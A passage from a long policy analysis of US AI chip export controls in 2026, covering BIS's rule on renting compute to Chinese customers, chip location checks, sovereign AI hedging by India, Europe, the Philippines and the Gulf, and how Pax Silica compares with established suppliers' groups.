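Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold: about 300 GB300s at most, or roughly four racks. The threshold is far below what a company needs to train a leading model. At full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount that defined a controlled model under the Diffusion Rule. BIS's limit therefore covers modest projects as well as the largest training runs.

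The total covers a single data center or a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across linked data centers.

Suppose an operator in Johor rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. The chips total 7.9 million TPP, and the operator needs no license. If a second Chinese company then rents 300, the total rises to 12.6 million, and the operator probably needs a license even though neither customer exceeds the threshold alone.

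A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, regardless of where the subsidiary that signs the contract is. The same test applies to Macau, Russia and the rest of the embargoed group, which has more than 20 members. BIS reviews license applications case by case, with no stated presumption of approval or denial.

The requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. Exporters and data centers must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule still applies after a chip is delivered. If a data center buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, whoever makes that change needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale.

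BIS did all this by attaching the condition to the chips and to changes in how a data center uses them, without declaring that remote access is an export. According to Wiley, the older position still stands but is much narrower. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable. An operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 might well dispute that taking on a new customer gives BIS authority over them.

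Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That sounds like a threat to stop selling them new chips, which would hurt a growing cloud company much more than one that already has all the hardware it wants.

The one broad exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat. ByteDance is the obvious beneficiary, since TikTok depends on recommendations. But a chip that ranks videos can be switched to training a language model, and an outsider can't tell which it is doing without access to the workload.

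The rule also addresses chips that a Chinese company might design itself and have a foreign factory produce under another firm's name. Factories must already presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to do so when the designer, or its parent, is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license.

### Licenses for five more countries

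The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even those with no link to China. BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica.

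Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license if their suppliers report the shipments, which Stan says they must do monthly. The limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to these buyers. Oracle, for example, wouldn't need a license under the five-country requirement to bring chips into Johor, but it would need one to provide ByteDance with more than about 760 H100s there, unless ByteDance used them for recommendations.

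Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choices. Trade figures and Megaspeed's data centers make a decent public case for listing Malaysia, as does Megaspeed's base in Singapore for listing that country, but a case for Brazil is much harder to find. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but the listed governments can't know what they would have to fix to get off the list.

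BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status under American export rules, and penalties for the companies involved. These threats might work better than the license requirement itself, because Malaysian police can enter a warehouse in Johor that BIS agents can't enter without Malaysia's permission.

### Gaps in the rule, and who enforces it

BIS counts computing power by supplier, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, 14,000 in all, with every operator below the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model across 20 separate sites, but it could run finished models or do thousands of smaller experiments.

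The headquarters test leaves another opening. A company with Chinese founders, staff and customers may have its legal and actual headquarters in Singapore. The ownership checks should catch a simple shell company, but it is less clear what an operator should do about a real business that has moved. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller, but the data center may see only the reseller's name on the invoice.

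Data centers inside the United States seem to fall outside the rule, because a chip shipped from California to Virginia hasn't been exported. A Chinese company could presumably still rent computing power there under the old opinions. American investigators could at least get the records more easily.

The rule could also push some customers from renting chips to buying smuggled ones. In April 2025, the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of better chips in about three months, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch AI. If Chinese companies lose several hundred thousand rented chips in February, the price of smuggled chips will probably rise, making smuggling more profitable.

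It is unclear how many people at BIS enforce these rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the bureau lacks the resources to stop smuggling. The new rule adds a lot of work, since staff must now decide licenses for data centers anywhere in the world, handle applications for five more countries, and read monthly reports. Those reports are a weak safeguard if staff don't have time to check them against other information.

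The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, would shift some of the work to companies. Its paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* finds that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and that only approved shippers carry the chips. These shippers would use tagged shipments and digital waybills that are harder to forge, and would report to BIS. This should help against fake paperwork but, like the cargo log planned for Panama, would miss servers that a buyer resells after delivery.

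### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant for that later stage. The usual design relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange took:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but would have to copy the key out of the hardware to make it seem closer.

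A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and the location check would then show only that the chip had stopped responding, not where it went. Even that would be a large improvement on learning about the smuggling from an indictment two years later. But location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, since a server in Johor would pass every check even if it ran all day for a company in Shenzhen.

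Huang told the Senate that Nvidia already has a system, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of chips beyond its direct customers, according to Mollman and Feldman. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it. A voluntary system will probably work least well on the buyers investigators want to check.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. Within six months of the bill becoming law, controlled chips would need a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS about chips that turned up in the wrong place. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would address renting by giving the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access. That would remove much of the legal doubt about the November rule. Neither bill appears to have become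 law by early December 2026.

Foreign buyers may dislike a chip that sends information to an American company. A government that chose its own data center for the sake of independence will not want hardware that can be queried from abroad. Congress could reduce the objection by limiting the check to the chip's location and excluding data about what the chip is doing, but that would also make the check less useful.

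### Counting the chips

Much of this dispute is about numbers that somebody could collect. An auditor could draw serial numbers at random from the shipping records of Nvidia and the server makers, then visit the sites where those servers should be. If 5 percent of servers were missing and the auditor checked 1,000, the result would usually fall between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent, a far narrower range than any current estimate gives. The sample would need to cover many sites, because one dishonest company can account for thousands of missing chips. Investigators would still have to trace some of the missing servers, since they might not be in China.

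If the audits found nearly every chip in place at large, American-run sites but a tenth missing at small cloud companies, Washington could reasonably let the large sites import freely and tighten limits on the small companies. Serious losses at the large sites would be much more damaging to the case for the Gulf agreements, which depends on those sites being secure.

The cloud companies' customer records would provide the best evidence on renting. ChinaTalk wants the companies to be required to identify foreign customers and report on them, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. The November rule may produce some of the same information sooner. By 17 February, the operator of every data center above the threshold should have applied for a license, and BIS could publish the total computing power in those applications without naming anyone. A total near one million H100 equivalents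 would confirm ChinaTalk's estimate, while a total of 50,000 would mean that the estimate was far too high, that operators had dropped their Chinese customers, or that most operators had decided not to tell BIS.

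## The case for buyers keeping other options

Singapore was among the first seven signers of the Pax Silica Declaration. Eleven months later, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to most buyers there. Governments that rely on American AI have seen how quickly the terms can change, and many want a way to carry on if Washington changes them again.

Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, argues that unease about American policy explains much of the interest in "sovereign AI". He counted about 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026, across more than 50 countries. Governments have other motives, such as jobs and support for national languages, so hedging against Washington explains only part of the increase. Most of these projects still depend on American suppliers. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit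 of Sovereign AI*, cites a CNAS finding that Nvidia supplied chips for 52 percent of the infrastructure projects tracked.

### What a government can keep at home

"Sovereign AI" has no agreed definition, and Joshi treats it as a spectrum. A government could try to keep any of four things at home, and some are easier to keep than others when it buys a full-stack package.

| Kept at home | What it means | What a package allows | What Washington could still do |
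|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records stay in the country | Whatever the contract provides | Order an American provider to hand over records |
| Operation | Local staff run the data center and choose its users | Possible, if the supplier agrees | Restrict software updates and support |
| Ownership | The government or a local company owns the building and chips | Possible | Block replacements and expansion |
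| Models | A local developer trains or adapts the model | Open-weight models, or a national champion's closed model if Commerce makes an exception | Leave the model out of the package |

The first row depends on the CLOUD Act, an American law that can require a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose stored records in its "possession, custody, or control", even if they are on a server abroad. A ministry could therefore keep every file in Paris and still be exposed if an American company ran the servers. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, but a model normally has to work on unencrypted text. Chavez thinks the strongest protection is to have a domestic operator handle the most sensitive work.

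The four also differ in how fast a cutoff would take effect. A closed model accessed over the internet can stop working the same day. Chips a government owns will run for years, although they gradually fall behind newer ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once a user has downloaded it. A government that mainly fears a sudden cutoff could therefore get a lot of protection from a modest number of its own chips and an open-weight model ready to run on them.

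Suppose a cutoff would cost a tax agency $30 million and a standby system costs $2 million a year (both figures are invented). The standby is worth buying if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 2 ÷ 30, or about 7 percent. The US government has ordered one such cutoff in about two years. In June 2026, it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The yearly risk could easily be above 7 percent, though one event is weak evidence. The agency might also lose much less than $30 million if older models kept working.

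An Indian opinion article, *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), argues that a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware may be more sovereign than an American model accessed through an interface, because the American company processes every query. The article is right about access and data, but running a model locally doesn't reveal whether its developer trained political bias or a hidden flaw into it, and India's relations with China are tense. The Exports Program also excludes Chinese models from its packages.

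### The American answer

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, gave the fullest American reply in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He told governments that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology" and that no country can realistically build the whole stack alone. He said American companies would build the infrastructure and the partner would own it. He also promised encryption for sensitive data, models that partners could adapt to local languages, and no attempt at vendor lock-in.

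He also announced the National Champions Initiative, which is meant to spare countries a choice between American technology and their own developers. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists a new World Bank fund and a Peace Corps branch whose volunteers would help partners use AI applications.

Kratsios is probably right that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most countries. Joshi, who is much more sympathetic to hedging, says the same of complete sovereignty. Brookings read Kratsios's speech as showing that the US was willing to fit its technology to local constraints. The program's rules, published two months later, were more restrictive than the speech, since a national champion's closed model needs special permission and can go only into packages for its home country.

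Chavez's main objection is that the offer covers control over how a system is set up and used, but not continued access. American officials have not guaranteed buyers uninterrupted access to the best technology, or a right to keep operating or switch suppliers if policy changes. Several companies raised continuity and legal exposure in their comments on the program, probably because foreign customers had been asking about them. In a later essay, *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, Chavez wrote that officials were trying to meet the demand for sovereignty without conceding that many countries are hedging against the United States.

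Washington's record since January 2025 gives some idea of how much a partner's status is worth.

| When | What Washington did | Effect on buyers | Did partner status help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Capped chip sales to about 120 countries | Tighter | Yes for 18 close allies, no for India or Poland |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the caps | Looser | It made little difference |
| December 2025 | Suspended work on its technology deal with Britain | Tighter | No |
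| June 2026 | Barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models | Tighter | No |
| July 2026 | Let approved recipients in the UAE import chips without a license | Looser | Yes, mainly because of military ties |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for most buyers in five countries | Tighter | No for Singapore |

The June order applied to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan just as it did to other countries, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Only the UAE clearly gained priority after the Exports Program began.

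On chips, though, most buyers are better off than they were under the Diffusion Rule. American policy changed six times in 22 months, which is still a problem for them because a data center takes years to plan, build and pay off.

More notice would help buyers. The November rule gave data centers with large Chinese customers 90 days to get a license. Anthropic's customers got almost no warning in June, when the company said it would "abruptly disable" the models, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Chavez wants clearer terms on when Washington may suspend access, and practical rights to move to another supplier. BIS could write minimum notice periods into its rules, but a later administration could remove them.

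### India buys chips and builds around them

India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said joining Pax Silica would help India establish a whole semiconductor industry (News On AIR, *Electronics and IT Minister Says India-US Pax Silica Declaration Key*, 2026). The Free Press Journal also quoted him as wanting to "position India as a trusted country". Trade was another likely reason for joining. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, linked the signing to better relations with Washington after disputes over tariffs and energy.

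In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) expects India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the United States. He wants Washington to assure buyers that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted.

India's program, the IndiaAI Mission, predates Pax Silica by almost two years. The cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for it in March 2024 and set aside 44 percent for computing power. The government aimed for 10,000 AI chips and had assembled around 38,000 by late 2025. Bhandari (2026) credits the mission in *Build, Not Buy* but complains that most Indian policy papers treat computing power only as something to buy. India's main processors are Nvidia and Google designs. The government can decide which Indian researchers use them, but it still needs American suppliers to get more.

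Micron and Tata plants in India are close to packaging chips at commercial scale, and Tata has an agreement with ASML for a factory that will make chips. None of these plants is close to producing an advanced AI chip.

India is also working with the UAE. In February 2026, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, using Emirati money and American chips under Indian data rules. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, the machine will have about as much computing power as 8,000 H100s. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) presents the deal as an alternative to the big American companies. The deal gives India an alternative to their cloud services, but the chips are still subject to American export law.

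According to Rhodium Group's October 2026 study *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, private companies committed over $300 billion to Indian data centers in about a year. That is about 240 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Indian customers use little of the computing power already there, so the new sites will mostly serve foreign customers. Rhodium Group thinks this makes it impossible for India to stay neutral, but it also gives India some leverage, because American companies need the capacity. Rhodium expects the Indian government to insist on reliable access to the best models, stable tariffs and a role in production.

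Rhodium Group also expected Chinese developers to try to rent India's spare computing power. About three weeks later, BIS required licenses for large rentals of this kind anywhere in the world. Indian operators with empty racks lost potential customers because of this US decision.

Indians were already arguing about dependence on foreign AI before the June order on Anthropic's models. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, had warned of "technological colonisation", and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) argued that the order supported his warning.

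### Europe's sovereignty plans run on American chips

France delayed the European Union's entry into Pax Silica. Member states failed to give the Commission a negotiating mandate on 27 March 2026 because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* that France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonize Europe. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join so that Europe could present a united front to Washington. Some countries had already signed on their own, which put pressure on the rest.

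On 3 June, the day ambassadors were due to approve joining, the European Commission proposed a package of laws and plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) estimates that the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Three American companies hold more than 70 percent of the EU's cloud market. The Commission wants a "full European technology stack", but it also wants trusted foreign partners and rejects decoupling, so it sees no contradiction in signing.

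European leaders grew more worried about dependence after Washington sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. Fortune (2026) reports that the sanctions led Microsoft to cancel his email account, and that Europeans began to fear a "kill switch" in American services.

One of the proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would set four levels of sovereignty for cloud companies that hold public-sector data. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, explains how American providers would fare:

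- **Level 1:** they would qualify.
- **Level 2:** they could qualify through "sovereign clouds" in which a European company holds the majority.
- **Level 3:** they would not qualify unless the Commission made an exception.
- **Level 4:** only providers under full EU control would qualify. This level would cover about 1 percent of public-sector data, such as defense records.

American companies could therefore keep much of this business, especially in countries that apply the levels leniently. The proposal is supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies, but that dependence has already limited it. According to Blancato, it has no "Buy European" requirement because its drafters wanted to avoid American retaliation.

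In July the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centers. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that up to €10 billion of public money should attract at least €20 billion from investors. The EU is also set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with Washington. That is about €37 billion by Euronews's conversion, more than the expected cost of all seven centers. Even the French developer Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia chips to train the preview of its latest large model.

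Europe will probably come to own and run more of its AI infrastructure without making the chips in it. Its best protection against a chip cutoff may be ASML, because American chip designers depend on factories that use the Dutch company's machines. Chavez similarly argues that a Pax Silica partner that supplies something essential has more leverage than one that only buys finished packages. After the June order, French and German intelligence agencies turned to European companies for AI services, according to The News International.

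### The Philippine hub and the protests against it

The Philippine government hopes its planned Pax Silica hub will move the country into better-paid parts of the chip industry. Semiconductors are already its largest export, but they come mostly from the lower end of the production chain. *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) reports official estimates of up to $70 billion in investment and 200,000 jobs. The investment would be spread over the next decade, according to an August Senate hearing cited by the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

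The hub could need up to 3 gigawatts of electricity and 65 to 90 million liters of water a day. If AI chips used most of the electricity, the computing equipment would cost around $60 billion at the price of Humain's AMD systems. That would use most of the $70 billion. Data centers employ few people once they are running, so creating 200,000 jobs would require many factories, which makes the official estimates hard to reconcile.

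The state agency in charge, the Bases Conversion and Development Authority, plans to treat and recycle surplus water from local waterways. It has mentioned a 500 MW solar contract with a Saudi company and discussions about a gas plant. Even in full sun, 500 MW would cover only a sixth of the hub's maximum demand.

Opponents of Pax Silica have been organizing since at least August, when they protested in monsoon rain (Marquez, 2026, *Rain or shine, No to Pax Silica*). By early September, Indigenous communities and campaigners had formed a national network against it (Rodriguez, 2026, *Indigenous communities, advocates launch network opposing Pax Silica*). Thousands marched in the week before President Trump arrived in Manila on 16 November. *Environmentalists Stand with Workers, Farmers and Indigenous Peoples against Pax Silica* (Center for Environmental Concerns, 2026) accuses police of violently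 breaking up a workers' march and arresting protesters. The center supports the protests, and its statement relies on initial reports.

Land is the most immediate issue. The Aeta, an Indigenous people, have a pending claim to ancestral land in the area, and some say the authority is already pressing them to leave. The authority's outgoing head, Joshua Bingcang, says the project will not displace Indigenous communities because a 1992 law set the site aside for industry, but that law doesn't show that nobody lives there. Le has also seen a letter from the authority telling a resident that New Clark City, the larger development around the hub, will affect the land they occupy.

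The government has kept some control, because the site will stay under Philippine law and public ownership, and foreign investors can only lease it. Cathleen De Guzman, who leads the opposition network, instead asks why officials can find water and power for the hub when many Filipino families lack both.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about security. The Australian Institute of International Affairs expects the hub to give Washington and its allies more reason to protect Philippine sea routes from China. De Guzman fears the hub will drag the country into their conflict with China. Both outcomes are plausible if the hub becomes important to American supply chains, but it would cause neither if it ended up as a mostly empty industrial zone.

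### The Gulf states trade some options for chips

Bhandari notes US concern that the UAE is working more with China on AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have many technology deals with Chinese companies, but the known ones are tiny compared with Stargate UAE. These deals preserve relationships and bargaining power, although they could not quickly replace American computing power.

The UAE has already given up some freedom in return for chips, including a reported promise to cut its AI ties with China. Its money may be its stronger protection against a cutoff, because the US would lose more by cutting off a country that pays for American data centers and puts American chips into projects such as the Indian supercomputer.

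Kazakhstan hedges more openly. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and, three weeks later, became a founding signatory of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to EconoTimes. The Pax Silica Declaration doesn't forbid this, so governments can sign it and keep their other options.

### What signing has brought so far

Governments mostly hope for chips, investment and a voice in the rules.

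Signing a pact has not by itself given Gulf states easier access to chips. Qatar still needs licenses, and the UAE owes its better terms mainly to military ties. India and the EU have also received no special treatment on chips since signing. The Philippines avoided the November license requirement imposed on several of its neighbors, perhaps only because it has fewer large data centers.

India's $300 billion in investment is the largest figure, but Rhodium Group attributes the boom largely to a 20-year tax holiday and other generous incentives. Malaysia attracted nearly $100 billion without joining Pax Silica. The Philippine hub is a more direct result of signing, since Washington announced it the same day the country joined, but its promised investment and jobs are still only estimates. The EU has no publicly known investment clearly traceable to its signature.

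India, Singapore and the UAE were among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they at least took part when Pax Silica's members defined what to protect. Signing didn't exempt Singapore from the new license requirement, which took effect four days later. European governments have more bargaining power because Washington wants the Netherlands and ASML on its side. If Washington rewrites the declaration to win their signatures, Europe will have gained a concession that a buyer outside the group could not easily get.

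## Whether these arrangements form a suppliers' bloc

The AI Action Plan asked allies not to sell to customers that the United States had turned away. Governments have made similar agreements on nuclear equipment and weapons technology, and the resulting groups provide a fairly precise test of whether the American AI arrangements form a suppliers' bloc. Members of such a bloc agree on what to control, whom to refuse and how to keep members from undercutting one another.

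### How a suppliers' group works

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries began meeting the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 and now with 42 members, does similar work for conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

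The founding documents of both groups start with an agreed list of goods to control, usually with technical thresholds. When a government asks to join, the existing members consider whether it makes or exports such goods and whether it has working export controls, and all of them must agree to admit it. Each member issues or refuses licenses under its own law, so no committee votes on a particular sale. Members also tell one another about sales they have refused.

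The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement differ on what other members may do after one member refuses a sale. Suppose Japan blocks the sale of a machine, and the buyer then asks a Dutch company for an essentially identical one. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for dual-use goods covered the machine, the Dutch government should not approve the sale without first consulting Japan. If it were one of Wassenaar's more sensitive goods, the Dutch government could approve the sale without consulting Japan and then tell the other members within 60 days.

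The two established groups are non-binding, like Pax Silica, which critics often dismiss for that reason. They rest on political commitments rather than treaties, and they have force because each member writes the common list into its own law and can prosecute exporters who ignore it.

### The American arrangements, feature by feature

| Feature | Pax Silica | American AI Exports Program | US export controls |
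|---|---|---|---|
| Common control list | No, only two broad definitions | No | A detailed list, but Washington writes it alone |
| Criteria for joining | None published | Rules for companies, not governments | Nobody joins; Washington sorts countries into groups |
| Licensing by each member | Each keeps its own policies, with no minimum | Leaves licensing to BIS | BIS decides, even for many foreign-made goods |
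| Notice of refusals | None known | None | No routine notice to allies known for AI chips |
| Rule against undercutting | None | None | American law restricts foreign companies directly |

Pax Silica has none of the five features in a form that a nuclear or Wassenaar official would recognize. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute early in 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, described the members as "capable partners" with "unique capabilities". Those capabilities could include a mine, a port or a sovereign wealth fund, and he did not mention export controls as a condition. Of the 23 countries that had signed by the end of June, 13 also belong to Wassenaar. The other ten include Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, all of which signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Israel and Singapore control many of the goods Wassenaar covers under their own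 laws, but Pax Silica doesn't require them to.

The Exports Program is further from a suppliers' group. A suppliers' group tries to stop its members from competing for customers that one of them has refused. The Exports Program has no such rule, and it gives American companies official help in winning customers, sometimes against competitors from allied countries.

American export controls come closest in practice to a rule against undercutting, and for advanced AI chips they already do much of what such a rule would do. If BIS refuses Nvidia a license for a Chinese customer, the foreign direct product rule generally prevents TSMC or Samsung from making an equivalent chip for that customer. The controls work less well for goods that contain little American technology, such as some chemicals and machine parts, and they give foreign companies a reason to design American technology out of their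 products. They also don't limit what Washington itself may approve.

Allied governments have their own controls, adopted partly under American pressure. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, ASML stopped selling some of its advanced equipment to China, and South Korean companies restricted memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese plants. These were separate bargains with Washington, and most predate Pax Silica.

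### Producers and buyers in one group

The chip industry would suit a suppliers' bloc in one respect, because many of its essential steps are concentrated in a few places. Elcano counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65 percent of the world market. Only a few suppliers control the points that matter most for advanced AI chips.

| What the producer supplies | Where | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
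|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs and design software | United States | Signed | Signed |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands | Signed in June 2026 | Not signed |
| Pure materials and specialized machinery | Japan | Signed | Signed |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Signed | Signed |
| Manufacturing of advanced processors | Taiwan | Separate joint statement | Not signed |

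Germany arguably belongs here too, since the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, but its government has signed only the first declaration. The ten governments that agreed in San Francisco on what to protect did not include those that oversee ASML and TSMC, the two companies whose cooperation matters most for a joint refusal to supply.

Most other members can't stop anyone from making an advanced chip. Qatar and the UAE mainly buy chips and invest in data centers. India has a growing industry but imports its AI processors. Chile, Australia and Kazakhstan are more useful for minerals, and Panama for its canal.

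Bringing these countries together makes sense if the group wants reliable supplies. It also helps against smuggling, because enforcement needs the cooperation of local police. But buyers and producers want different things from a control list. A producer may accept limits on its sales for the sake of security, while a buyer would be agreeing to limits on its own imports. If every member had to consent, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Qatar could hold up a rule on chips for the Gulf. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reduces this problem by seeking members that can supply the goods on its list.

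The group's membership has also moved away from its original logic. When the group was new, Elcano distinguished "allies", which help build the technology, from "clients", which buy it on Washington's terms. It said India and most of Southeast Asia were absent because they lacked the most advanced capabilities, and reported that American officials compared the group to the G7. India, the Philippines and El Salvador have since joined, so the members now include some of the countries Elcano had classed as clients.

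Pax Silica still lacks some useful partners. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the absence of Canada and Mexico among the common criticisms. Malaysia, Vietnam and Mexico all package or test chips, according to Elcano, but none belongs to the group. An agreement among the current members would leave out several places where a controlled chip could change hands.

### Singapore's two days in November

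Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, BIS announced that most buyers in Singapore would need licenses for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion.

At a conference in San Francisco on 17 November, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said her government was studying the rule and would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She also saw a strong basis for continued cooperation with Washington. Neither Teo nor a government spokesperson attacked the rule in the reported statements, though the spokesperson was more defensive, calling Singapore "a trusted international business hub" that does not condone companies using it to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as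 a ‘trusted business hub’*).

It is unclear how much warning Singapore had. According to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), two ministries said they had been discussing the scope of the controls with American officials, but did not say whether those talks began before the announcement. The State Department convened the meeting where Singapore signed, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the timing may reflect poor coordination within the US government.

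A license requirement doesn't by itself disprove the existence of a bloc, since a license can be granted. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still require licenses for many sales to one another. Buyers in Singapore can apply for Nvidia's newest chips, which puts them in a much better position than buyers in China.

The dispute over investigations is stronger evidence of disunity. The US and Singapore have both been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips unaccounted for. Ng reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry says it repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with its own investigations and received little, especially in a case involving the American server maker Supermicro. This is only Singapore's account, but if it is accurate, two founding members of Pax Silica were failing to share evidence on the two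 largest known smuggling cases, almost a year after they had jointly recognized that cooperating on enforcement was important. They could share evidence without a treaty or a control list.

The nine foreign signers of the San Francisco Declaration also face at least four different American policies on chips, from generally license-free imports in Japan and India to license requirements in Qatar. The United States set all of these policies on its own, though it may have a good reason for each.

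### What Washington sells to China

In December 2025, the month the State Department launched Pax Silica, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. In return, the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect its share as a tariff. Nvidia still can't sell China its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

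On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a rarely exercised power to release licensing records for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26 percent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026.

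An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed. If most of the approved chips were H200s, the approvals came to around 880,000 H100 equivalents. That is five times what BIS approved for G42 and Humain together in November 2025, and about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than the United States approved. As of 11 May, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). By then, the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it began letting in small numbers of H200s case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance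 outside the mainland.

In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in H200 sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that would be 96,000 chips, roughly consistent with about 10,000 for each of the ten companies Washington had approved. Nvidia then stopped shipping without explaining why.

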